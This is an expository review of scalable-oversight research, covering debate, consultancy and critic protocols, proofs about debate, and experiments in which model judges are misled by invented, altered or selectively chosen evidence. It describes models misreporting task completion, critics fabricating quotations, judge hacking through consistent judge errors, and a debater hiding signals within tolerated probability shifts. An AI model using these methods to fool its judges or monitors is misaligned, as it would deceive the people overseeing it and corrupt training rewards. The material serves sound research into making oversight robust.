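# Scalable oversight when the judge model can be misled by planted evidence

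## How a weaker model judges a stronger one, and where false evidence enters

Scalable oversight is the problem of getting a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. Research on it consists largely of designing protocols, which are fixed rules about who argues, who may see what and who decides. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists debate, self-critique and prover-verifier games among the proposals. In all of them, a judge accepts or rejects what a model produces, such as an answer, a piece of code or a research report. The judge is either a person or a weaker model that its developers trust. The verdict may determine what a user sees. It may also serve as a reward in training the stronger model, which then learns to produce more of whatever the judge accepts.

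Developers have mainly steered language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards output that human raters like. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the request. The difficulty can start much earlier. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a person who only reads a program may be unable to tell whether it will run. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level, and expect supervision to get harder as the gap between AI and human abilities widens, especially when AI works at machine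 scale and speed. Their plan therefore uses AI for part of the oversight. But people must already trust the overseeing AI, which in practice tends to mean using an older or smaller model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), call it a natural path for developers to let each generation of models judge the next.

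A weaker judge works largely from material the stronger model supplies, and that material can be false. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on impossible coding tasks in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Planted evidence is material that a model gives the judge to support a false conclusion. In most experiments, researchers arrange for it themselves, by telling a model to defend a wrong answer or by tampering with a document, so that they know exactly what the judge should reject.

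### The protocols

The baseline for every protocol is direct answering, in which the judge gets only the question and candidate answers.

In consultancy, one model argues for one answer unopposed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a comparison for debate. Their consultant defended the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, while the judge asked questions and chose when to stop. They meant this as a worst case of learning from human feedback, where raters who cannot tell true from false reward whatever sounds true. It is arguably too harsh, since it forces a model to defend answers it would never have given. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore prefer open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026)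 observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person who questions one chatbot about its answer and then decides whether to rely on it is already taking part in a consultancy.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers over a set number of rounds, each attacking what the other has said, and the judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, conjecturing that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Theorists have since proved versions of this claim under idealised conditions. Variants let the judge ask questions between rounds (interactive debate) or let one debater choose its side (open debate).

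A critic has a narrower job than a debater. It looks for faults in an answer that another model, the solver, has already given. In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic may also agree with the answer. Kenton, Janzer and their co-workers trained the solver and critic against each other. If a fraction r of the judge's votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. Critics help judges notice flaws they would have missed, but critics also report flaws that are not there. So a critic, too, can plant false evidence that a correct answer is wrong.

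Weak-to-strong supervision gives the judge no help. Burns and colleagues first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. The hope is that the large model is already capable of doing the task well and needs only a rough indication of what people want, so it won't copy the mistakes. With labels from a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 typically closed about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Planted evidence does harm at the labelling stage, because if it misleads the labeller, the false label becomes training data for the larger model.

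### One question under consultancy and under debate

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. One question is about the part a girl called Teena plays in the first two chapters. The correct answer is that she joins her friend Eddie on a hike to prospect for uranium, they find nothing, and they have lunch. The wrong answer is that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the hike.

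A single consultant who must defend the isotopes as the answer can quote Eddie explaining, in detail, how scientists slide small pieces of material into holes in a uranium pile. Both the explanation and the hike are in the story. If the judge asks for more, the consultant can quote other such passages. Khan and colleagues remark that a lone consultant could easily find convincing quotations for either answer.

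In the actual debate, the debater for the isotopes made this case. Its opponent replied that Eddie gives the explanation at dinner, well after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. The isotopes debater quoted another genuine line from the same conversation and argued that the timing hardly mattered, since Teena was learning throughout. The human judge concluded that the conversation took place at dinner and gave the correct answer a probability of 85%. The judge had needed one fact about where a passage came from, and only the opponent had a reason to supply it.

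In a consultancy from the same experiments, by contrast, the judge leaned towards the wrong answer, at 55%. The question was why nobody in town knows a man named Haron Gorka, who is a visitor from another star. The consultant argued that he uses a false name, quoting the post office worker and the police, none of whom had heard of him. The judge asked whether he might be an interstellar visitor, but the consultant never mentioned the line "We've been tripping for centuries, visiting every habitable star system".

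In both cases the judge faced an information gap, meaning that the debaters could read material that the judge could not. Without the stories, model judges answered 48% of such two-way questions correctly, about the same as chance, against 92.5% for a judge who had the text. In a capability gap, everyone sees the same material but the debaters are better at the task. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, both models could see every puzzle in full, but working alone the debater solved 62.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles and the judge 12.5%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argue that research should not rely on information gaps alone, because future systems will probably exceed their supervisors in reasoning and knowledge as well.

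How a judge can detect planted evidence depends on which gap it faces. If the gap is in information, the judge can't look up a quotation, so it depends on the opponent or an outside check. If the gap is in capability, the judge could in principle catch every false statement about the shared material by rereading it. Only experiments can show whether the judge actually rereads the material and understands it.

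### Invented, altered and selected evidence

Planted evidence comes in three forms, and a study of one may say little about the others.

Invented evidence cites something that does not exist, such as a quotation nobody wrote or a source nobody published. It can mislead a judge even without an information gap. When Kenton, Janzer and their co-workers weakened their judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and keeping its replies under fifty words, the critic began making up direct quotations from the solution under review. The judge was easily swayed even though it had access to that solution.

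Altered evidence is real evidence that has been changed, for instance by corrupting the output of a software tool or deleting an entry from a register. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) took a real index of internet standards and removed half the entries that record which document replaced which. A lookup for an obsolete standard then wrongly returned "in force".

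Every word of selected evidence is genuine, but it misleads through what surrounds it or what is missing, as with the isotopes passage and the consultant's silence about Gorka's travels. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The line between selected and altered evidence is not always clear. Shah, Kakade and Patel also tried wording the damaged entry as "no replacement recorded", which was true, but the judges still caught fewer outdated citations than they did with no record at all.

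The forms of false evidence call for different defences. Searching for a source can expose an invented one, and comparing a passage with the original can expose an alteration. For quotations, a program can do both by matching each one against the source text before the judge reads it. A quotation that passes is called a verified quotation. Selective evidence passes these checks because nothing in the passage is wrong. To catch it, someone has to know what the rest of the material contains and have a reason to bring it up.

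### What fabrication does to honest evidence

Fabrication does harm even when the judge knows about it, because it makes honest evidence that looks the same less informative. Suppose a supporting passage appears in a document with probability 0.8 if the answer is true and 0.2 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a judge who sees the passage should multiply the odds that the answer is true by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the judge starts from even odds, belief in the answer rises to 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%.

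Suppose that whoever argues for a false answer forges the item whenever it is missing, and that the forgery goes undetected with probability u. For a false answer, the item is really there with probability 0.2, and in the other 0.8 of cases the judge accepts a forgery with probability u. The second figure becomes 0.2 + 0.8u, and the multiplier becomes 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8u).

| Chance that a forgery escapes (u) | Chance of seeing the item if the answer is false | Multiplier | Belief from even odds |
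|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 | 50% |

At u = 0.75, the item is worthless as evidence, even for honest parties who really have it. Above 0.75, it counts slightly against the answer, because a liar can show it more than 80% of the time and an honest party only 80%. This assumes the judge knows u. A judge who has not noticed the forgeries will keep multiplying the odds by 4 and be 80% sure of answers that are as likely false as true.

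Even an imperfect check is useful if it lowers u. Bringing u down from 0.75 to 0.25 turns a worthless item into one that doubles the odds. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea in their protocol, which counts a passed check as evidence only if the check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. In their example, an organiser tests a conference schedule by checking one of its J requirements at random. If the schedule contains a conflict, the test reveals it with probability at least 1/J. With ten requirements, a pass therefore multiplies the odds that the schedule has no conflict by at least 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, a small gain that the model cannot reduce however persuasively it argues.

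Each item of evidence multiplies the odds separately only if the items are independent. Three independent items that each multiply the odds by 4 would raise even odds to 64 to 1, whereas three copies of one such item would raise them only to 4 to 1. Model judges do not reliably account for this. In the experiments of *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), extra copies of a report moved judges from "Unsure" to "True".

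### Measures

Most experiments ask the judge to accept or reject, which leaves four possible outcomes. Write TP for right answers accepted, FN for right answers rejected, FP for wrong answers accepted and TN for wrong answers rejected. Then:

- Judge accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- False acceptance rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Matthews correlation coefficient = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

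The Matthews coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose a judge rules on 100 right and 100 wrong answers and accepts an answer whenever the item from the table appears. With no forgeries, it accepts 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 80%, its false acceptance rate is 20% and its coefficient is 0.6. These become 70%, 40% and 0.41 at u = 0.25, and 50%, 80% and 0 at u = 0.75.

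Accuracy alone can make a judge look better than it is. If 90 answers in 100 are right, a judge who accepts everything scores 90% but has a false acceptance rate of 100%. The effect was milder in the human consultancy of Michael and colleagues, where overall accuracy was 74% although dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. The problem disappears in a debate between one right and one wrong answer, because every error is a false acceptance. Elasky and colleagues add that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. They report their own results as macro-F1, the unweighted average of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN), which penalises a judge who favours one verdict.

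Performance gap recovered measures a method against a floor and a ceiling:

- Performance gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's own score as the baseline and the strong model's score after training on correct labels as the ceiling. Kenton, Janzer and their co-workers use the same formula, but their baseline is training with a judge and no critic, and their ceiling is training on automatically checked answers. Their peak accuracies were 72.63% for the baseline, 74.74% for debate and 77.30% for the ceiling, so debate recovered 2.11 points of the 4.67-point gap, or 45%. When the gap is this small, a large percentage recovered can reflect a small gain in accuracy.

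### Random errors and exploitable ones

None of these measures shows whether a judge's errors follow a pattern. Suppose two judges each accept 20% of wrong answers. The first errs at random, independently on each reading, so a majority vote over nine readings cuts its false acceptance rate to about 2%. The second is always misled by the same feature, perhaps a confident tone or a certain style of citation. It can give the same verdict on all nine readings, in which case the vote doesn't correct its errors.

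A model in training can learn to win the judge's approval by exploiting patterns in the judge's errors instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking. Sampling the judge repeatedly does not prevent this. The 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues averaged eight separate votes for every reward, and the model without a critic still learned to get wrong answers accepted. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same of AI-written research, where optimising for approval leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. In debate, a judge may be wrong on only a tiny fraction of the questions people normally ask, but *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* raises the possibility that trained debaters will steer the argument until the judge is wrong on most of the questions it receives.

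A judge's consistent errors can be exploited even without training. Best-of-N sampling, a low-compute substitute for training, generates N outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose a model writes 16 independent defences of a wrong answer, each with a 20% chance of getting past the judge. If the judge errs at random, the highest-scoring defence still has only a 20% chance of passing a second reading. If the judge's errors are consistent, the chance that at least one defence triggers them is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%, and that defence will pass every time.

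## What proofs about debate guarantee when one side lies

Repeating the judgment does not correct errors that the judge makes consistently, so the protocol's rules have to stop a liar from triggering them. Theorists ask which rules let an honest debater win against any lie, and what assumptions about the judge this requires. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines the game that most later proofs modify. The game is zero-sum, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either to lie. In the examples below, Alice makes a claim and Bob attacks it.

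### One path through a large argument

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 16. The right answer is six, but Alice says seven. The rules require her to give a count for each half of the range. She correctly says that four are below 8, so she has to claim three from 8 to 15, where there are only two (11 and 13). Bob challenges the count for the upper half. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second count. She then claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob challenges the count for 14–15, and Alice has to say which number she means. She says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses.

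Each round halves the range, so a dispute over 16 numbers takes four rounds and one over a billion takes about 30. The judge only has to add up Alice's counts and test a single number. If Alice had said six and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

Complexity theory describes which problems debate can solve. A judge that runs in polynomial time, so that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, can solve the problems in the class P by itself. If a model supplies a solution and the judge only checks it, the judge can handle problems in the class NP. One more move lets the judge settle statements of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H(x, y) is true". Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y to try to make H false, and the judge computes H. Further moves allow more alternations of "there is" and "for every". If the number of moves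 can also grow polynomially, debate covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew how to write every PSPACE problem as an alternating statement of this kind. Alice has a good choice at every turn if the statement is true, and Bob does if it is false. The full justification is a tree with exponentially many branches, but the judge sees only the one path that the two players choose.

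These guarantees assume optimal play. Finding the best move may take exponential time, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy because they do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem also assumes that the judge settles the last claim correctly. When debaters reveal parts of something the judge can't see in full, those parts must be genuine. Some evidence must also be revealed, because two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever uncovers it.

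"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with handwritten digits. Two search programs, one honest and one lying, argued over which digit an image showed by taking turns revealing pixels to a classifier that could not see the image. They could not lie about a pixel but could choose pixels that misled, so any planted evidence was real but selectively shown. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. After a six-pixel debate, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit and could adapt the lie during the debate.

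### One invented item among twenty

In these games, the honest opponent helps mainly by knowing where the fault is. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 20 items of evidence all being genuine, and she has invented one. If the judge has time to check only three and picks them at random, it has a 15% chance of finding the fake. If Bob, her honest opponent, recognises the fake and names it, the judge needs only one check.

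Debate saves the judge more reading as the argument gets longer. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits a judge has to read. Alice writes out every intermediate value of a computation, Bob names one step whose result does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has s simple logical operations, the judge reads log₂ s bits to find the step Bob named and three more to check it, one for its result and two for its inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the total at around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. By their formula, the judge reads 23 bits for a computation with a million operations and 43 for one with a trillion.

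No protocol can do much better if the answer depends on all n bits of the input. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on those already read, could look in at most 2ᵏ places, so k must be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this minimum by at most a few bits.

Bob always finds the faulty step in this proof because the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without that assumption, or with a check that can fail, the 20 items look different:

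| Situation | Chance of exposing the one fake |
|---|---|
| Bob names the fake, and the check is reliable | 100% |
| Bob names it, but the check catches only 80% of fakes | 80% |
| Bob can narrow it down to five items, and the judge checks three | 60% |
| Bob cannot tell which item is fake, and the judge checks three at random | 15% |
| The same, with a check that catches only 80% of fakes | 12% |

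The judge can use all three checks on the item that Bob names. If the check fails at random, this raises the chance of catching a fake from 80% to 99%. If a well-made fake passes every time, repeating the check doesn't help.

An unreliable check can also hurt an honest Alice. Suppose all 20 items are genuine and the check wrongly flags two of them. A dishonest Bob who names an item at random defeats the true answer 10% of the time, but if he knows which two items the check gets wrong, he can defeat it every time by naming one of them.

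### When the opponent cannot find the fault

A dishonest debater can make an argument that the opponent knows is flawed without being able to find the flaw. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with prime numbers. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, so they know at least one of her claims is false. To identify which one, her opponent Bob would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Alice can't locate the false claim either, but she can make the argument without knowing where it is.

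This puts the judge back at 15% in the checking example, and recursion makes it worse. If every claim splits into 20 and the fault lies three levels down, Bob has a 1 in 8,000 (20³) chance of finding it by guessing. The judge also can't accept Bob's word that there is a fault somewhere, because he could say the same of a sound argument. Obfuscation arose naturally in earlier experiments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that debaters may tend towards it in some settings.

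One remedy is to state every detail. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the liar can use exponentially many. However, Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a change to a program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

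*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the version of debate for computations that involve chance. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1. Both debaters contribute to a random number that determines the bit, so neither controls it. Bob may stop the debate at any step and dispute her probability. The judge then samples that step many times from the source of ground truth, such as human judgement or a search tool, and rules against Alice if her probability is too far off. If Bob never objects, the final bit decides the outcome.

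The shared random number prevents Alice from picking the "random" outcomes herself. In the 2018 game she could do this, making every step look plausible even though the end result was very improbable. But the proof's constants are far from practical. Even if small errors in the steps shift the final probability by no more than their own size, the formula requires more than ten million samples of the disputed step.

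Prover-estimator debate allows Alice to leave details unstated and gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, she earns a reward proportional to his error. In the early rounds, that error is measured by comparing Bob's successive estimates with each other, and in the last round by comparing them with human judgement.

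Suppose one of 20 items is fake and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is fake and that each has a 5% chance of being fake. Since Alice doesn't know which item is fake, whichever one she picks is probably genuine. In that case Bob's estimate was off by only five percentage points, and she gains very little.

A dishonest Bob can use the same reply against an honest Alice. If all 20 items are genuine, he can still insist that exactly one is fake. He would be denying her conclusion outright, although none of his 20 estimates would be off by more than five points. The two cases look the same under the rules, so the guarantee for true claims needs a further condition, called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

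A conclusion that needs all 20 items has ρ = 20, because a 5% doubt about each can be enough to overturn it. A conclusion that needs only a majority can be much more stable. Suppose two thirds of all studies support a drug. A quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong to bring support down to half. So each supporting study would need a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and ρ = 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. If Alice is honest, can answer every part and has a stable argument d levels deep, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob can limit her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, using computing power comparable to hers. Bob's guarantee does not depend on stability, so an unstable argument loses even if it is true. This makes the protocol less useful but does not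 make it less safe.

The result holds only on average over questions, so it may fail on a particular one. The computation Bob needs also grows with 2^(3q) for a claim split into q parts, which is 2⁶⁰ for 20 parts. The proof therefore suits only claims that split into a few parts. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version fixes by redefining stability. Researchers have also tried to train models under these rules.

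*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that removes the averaging. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick a part of it at random, using probabilities the protocol prescribes, and continue the debate there. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support her claim, and that a majority would be enough. If she is lying about the majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. Picking at random from the papers she counts as support therefore catches her with probability at least 1/4.

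With three such levels and 99 papers at each, a full search would cover 99³ = 970,299 items. One debate catches the lie with probability at least 1/64, and 191 independent debates catch it with probability above 95%. If Alice claims the support of only 50 of the 99 papers, one misreported paper could reverse the result, so Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him reject such an argument. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can need substantially fewer human judgements than theirs unless it exploits some knowledge of how people judge.

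Stability can partly make up for an opponent who doesn't recognise fakes. If the conclusion in the checking example needs only a majority of the 20 items, it is false only if Alice has invented at least ten. Three random checks then find a fake at least 89% of the time, compared with at least 15% when the conclusion needs every item. Many mathematical proofs are fragile because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit those parts of an argument to a computer proof checker.

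### Selected evidence and short debates

Even if nobody can invent or alter evidence, a debate may reach the wrong answer because it ends too soon. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) describe the world as a long list of features, and each debater reveals one per round. They exclude lies about features, reasoning that an opponent could point out such a lie and the judge could test and penalise it. Debaters can therefore mislead the judge only by choosing which features to reveal. The judge applies Bayes' rule correctly to each feature but ignores the fact that a debater chose it.

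If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the debate reaches the correct answer, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. If it depends on even one more, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. Some questions favor the liar, for instance when the honest side must show that all K conditions hold while the liar only has to avoid mentioning them. A liar can also stall by raising a problem that sounds serious and takes the honest side several rounds to answer.

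Debates over independent pieces of evidence are less problematic, but they can also be too short. Suppose the true answer has ten genuine items of evidence in its favour, each of which doubles its odds, and the false answer has three, also genuine, each of which quadruples the odds against the truth. Together, the evidence favours the truth by 2¹⁰ to 4³, or 16 to 1. A judge who starts from even odds and hears three items from each side weighs 2³ against 4³ and gives the truth a probability of 11%, even though the honest debater has made no mistake. The odds are even after six rounds and 2 to 1 in favour of the truth after seven, but the judge reaches the correct 94% only after ten.

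Kovařík and Carey note that if swapping the order in which the debaters speak changes their scores a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. This warning sign can be checked without knowing the correct answer.

### Where the ground truth comes from

Each of these proofs depends on something the debaters cannot falsify. The table shows what that is for each proof and what goes wrong if someone has tampered with it.

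| Protocol | Source of ground truth | Effect of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The 2018 debate game | The judge's own check of one simple claim, using context that the debaters reveal truthfully | A false piece of context can decide the debate |
| Naming one faulty step | The true input, from which the judge can read single bits | The judge gets the right answer for the altered input |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Repeated samples of one disputed step from human judgement or an outside tool | Accurate figures can look wrong and false ones accurate |
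| Prover-estimator debate | Human judgement in the last round | The final reward favours whoever agrees with the false source |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Human judgement of the last part that Bob picks | The chance of catching a lie falls, possibly to zero |
| Revealing features | A test that shows a feature's true value | Lies about features start to pay |

The theorems still hold after tampering, but the answer they guarantee may be false because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate looks up 15 in a list of primes to which someone has added it. Alice's count of seven now survives every challenge, so Bob cannot win even though he is right. If the verdict also serves as a reward, training will teach Bob to agree with the list.

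The effect of altered evidence depends on the question. Changing one bit of a file always changes whether it contains an even number of ones, but rarely changes whether it has more ones than zeros. Verifying a quotation shows only that the document contains it. The document itself may be false, and none of these protocols checks for that.

### Judges who err, and juries

The last check can also fail because the judge is wrong. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving assumes that the judge errs on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. He then begins to construct a debate in which Bob may change some of the judge's answers to suit himself. If Alice can still win, her argument does not depend on any particular answer being right.

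This requirement resembles stability, which limits how fast errors grow from level to level. If answers at the bottom are wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion d levels up is wrong with probability at most ρᵈε. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an error rate of 0.1% can grow to 6.4%, and one of 1% to 64%. This bound covers errors that occur regardless of where the debate goes, but not errors that the debaters steer towards.

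Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. This helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have correlation r, the average of n votes is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated this correlation for juries made of a single model and found 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges on one benchmark. At those correlations, nine votes are about as precise as 1.05 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.4 for MiniMax.

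Mixing model families did not make the judges' errors independent either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that voting helped human judges, but larger panels brought no significant gain for model judges.

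Planted evidence is likely to raise the correlation between jurors' errors further, since every juror reads the same fake. Adding a tenth juror who reads the same material may barely improve the verdict, but a juror who can look up the source may expose the fake alone. A simple majority would still outvote that juror unless the rules let a failed source check override the vote.

### Acceptance through passed checks alone

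Zhang and colleagues' protocol has no opponent. One model defends a claim, and a person accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. In their conference example, the organiser fixes the schedule, the source records and the full list of J requirements before the conversation starts, so the model can't influence what the random checks cover. Each check compares the model's answer with the records. The organiser may also ask the model for explanations, but these don't count in its favour.

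A correctly executed check misses a conflict with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J. People make mistakes, so let c be the lowest probability with which the organiser carries out a check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The organiser accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of false acceptance they will tolerate, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out. If the claim is false, the evidence cannot grow on average, however the model adapts its answers, so by a standard inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

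With ten requirements, perfect checking and δ = 5%, the organiser needs 29 passes. That is more work than checking all ten requirements once, because random draws can pick the same requirement more than once. The method saves work when each check is likely to expose an error. For example, Freivalds' check, a randomised test, exposes a wrong matrix product with probability at least 1/2, so five passes are enough for the same δ.

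Extra checks can also cause true claims to be rejected. If the organiser carries out 98% of checks correctly, the ten-requirement review needs 30 passes. Even if the model always answers well, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is then only 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

This design gives a persuasive but false explanation no weight unless it affects a check. But the guarantee depends on the records being intact. If the model has altered the speakers' recorded availability, the cited entries match, the check passes, and the bound on false acceptance no longer applies. In two simulations, Zhang and colleagues told a model to defend wrong answers, and a second model acting as verifier rejected most of its defences. The simulations involved no people, so they do not show what value of c to expect from human participants.

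### What else the transcript conveys

A correct verdict does not determine what else the judge comes to believe. A debater with the right answer usually has several ways to win. Holland and colleagues imagine one that uses this choice to pursue a hidden objective, but only as far as it can without lowering its chance of winning below some threshold. To do this, it never has to cause a wrong verdict or break a rule.

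Their example is doubly-efficient debate, in which Bob can successfully dispute Alice's probabilities only if they are off by more than a set tolerance. Within that tolerance, Alice can shift every probability slightly up or down to signal a fact unrelated to the question. The information she conveys in each round grows with the square of the shift, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

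Suppose the random error in each figure is normally distributed and typically ten times as large as the tilt. Someone who knows the neutral values can guess the direction of the tilt from one figure with 54% accuracy. Averaging 100 figures raises the accuracy to 84%, and averaging 400 raises it to 98%. Each figure is accurate enough to pass, and the verdict is still correct.

This proof measures how much the transcript reveals about the hidden fact, not whether the judge ends up with a false belief. But a debater has the same freedom when selecting evidence, and can choose which true statements to present, in what order and with what emphasis, to influence how the judge decides a later question. As a partial defence, Holland and colleagues have the opponent compare figures across a sliding window of rounds, which can expose a steady bias too small to notice in any one round. This adds work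 for the judge and limits only this kind of signalling.

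## Tests of single judges shown false sources, records and labels

The proofs assume that the judge gets its last check right and that nobody has tampered with its source. Researchers have tested what model judges do when an answer comes with a false signal, such as a register entry, a reviewer's note or an earlier score. In most of these tests, the judge could have found the truth in other material it was given.

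### Changing the signal and nothing else

A judge that accepts a wrong answer with a false note attached might have accepted it without the note too. Researchers therefore show the same judge the same answer twice and change only the note. If the verdicts differ consistently over many answers, the note is the cause. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call a judge cue-invariant if

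Pr(verdict | texts, cue) = Pr(verdict | texts),

where a cue is anything shown with the texts that has no bearing on their quality. They had judges compare summaries with no labels, with true labels, with the labels swapped, and with an official-looking badge that carried no information. The badge shows how much of an effect comes from adding anything at all to the prompt.

### A register with missing entries

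The November 2026 study by Shah, Kakade and Patel includes a particularly clean case, a damaged index of the numbered internet standards called RFCs. The researchers took 48 cases from the index in which a newer RFC had replaced an older one, and wrote four answers for each. One answer, the fault, cites the old RFC when the question's date is after its replacement. The other three are correct. One cites the newer RFC, one cites the old RFC when the question's date is before its replacement, and one, the decoy, cites an old RFC that a newer one amended but did not replace. A judge that objects to every old document would catch the fault but also raise two false alarms.

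One fault is an outdated citation. The question is which document specifies "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment" as of October 2026, and the answer cites RFC 6312, from July 2011. The judge also sees RFC 6342, which replaced it a month later and has the same title and abstract. Shah and colleagues removed the sentences in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement, so the judge had to infer that one document had replaced the other.

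When given a line from the intact index, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, but a program that looks up the document would do the same. The researchers then deleted a random half of the replacements from the index. For the 24 faults affected, the line about the cited RFC now read "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 faults each judge caught for each of four ways of presenting the damaged index.

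| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Marked as an unverified note | With a warning that the index is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Lookup program | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

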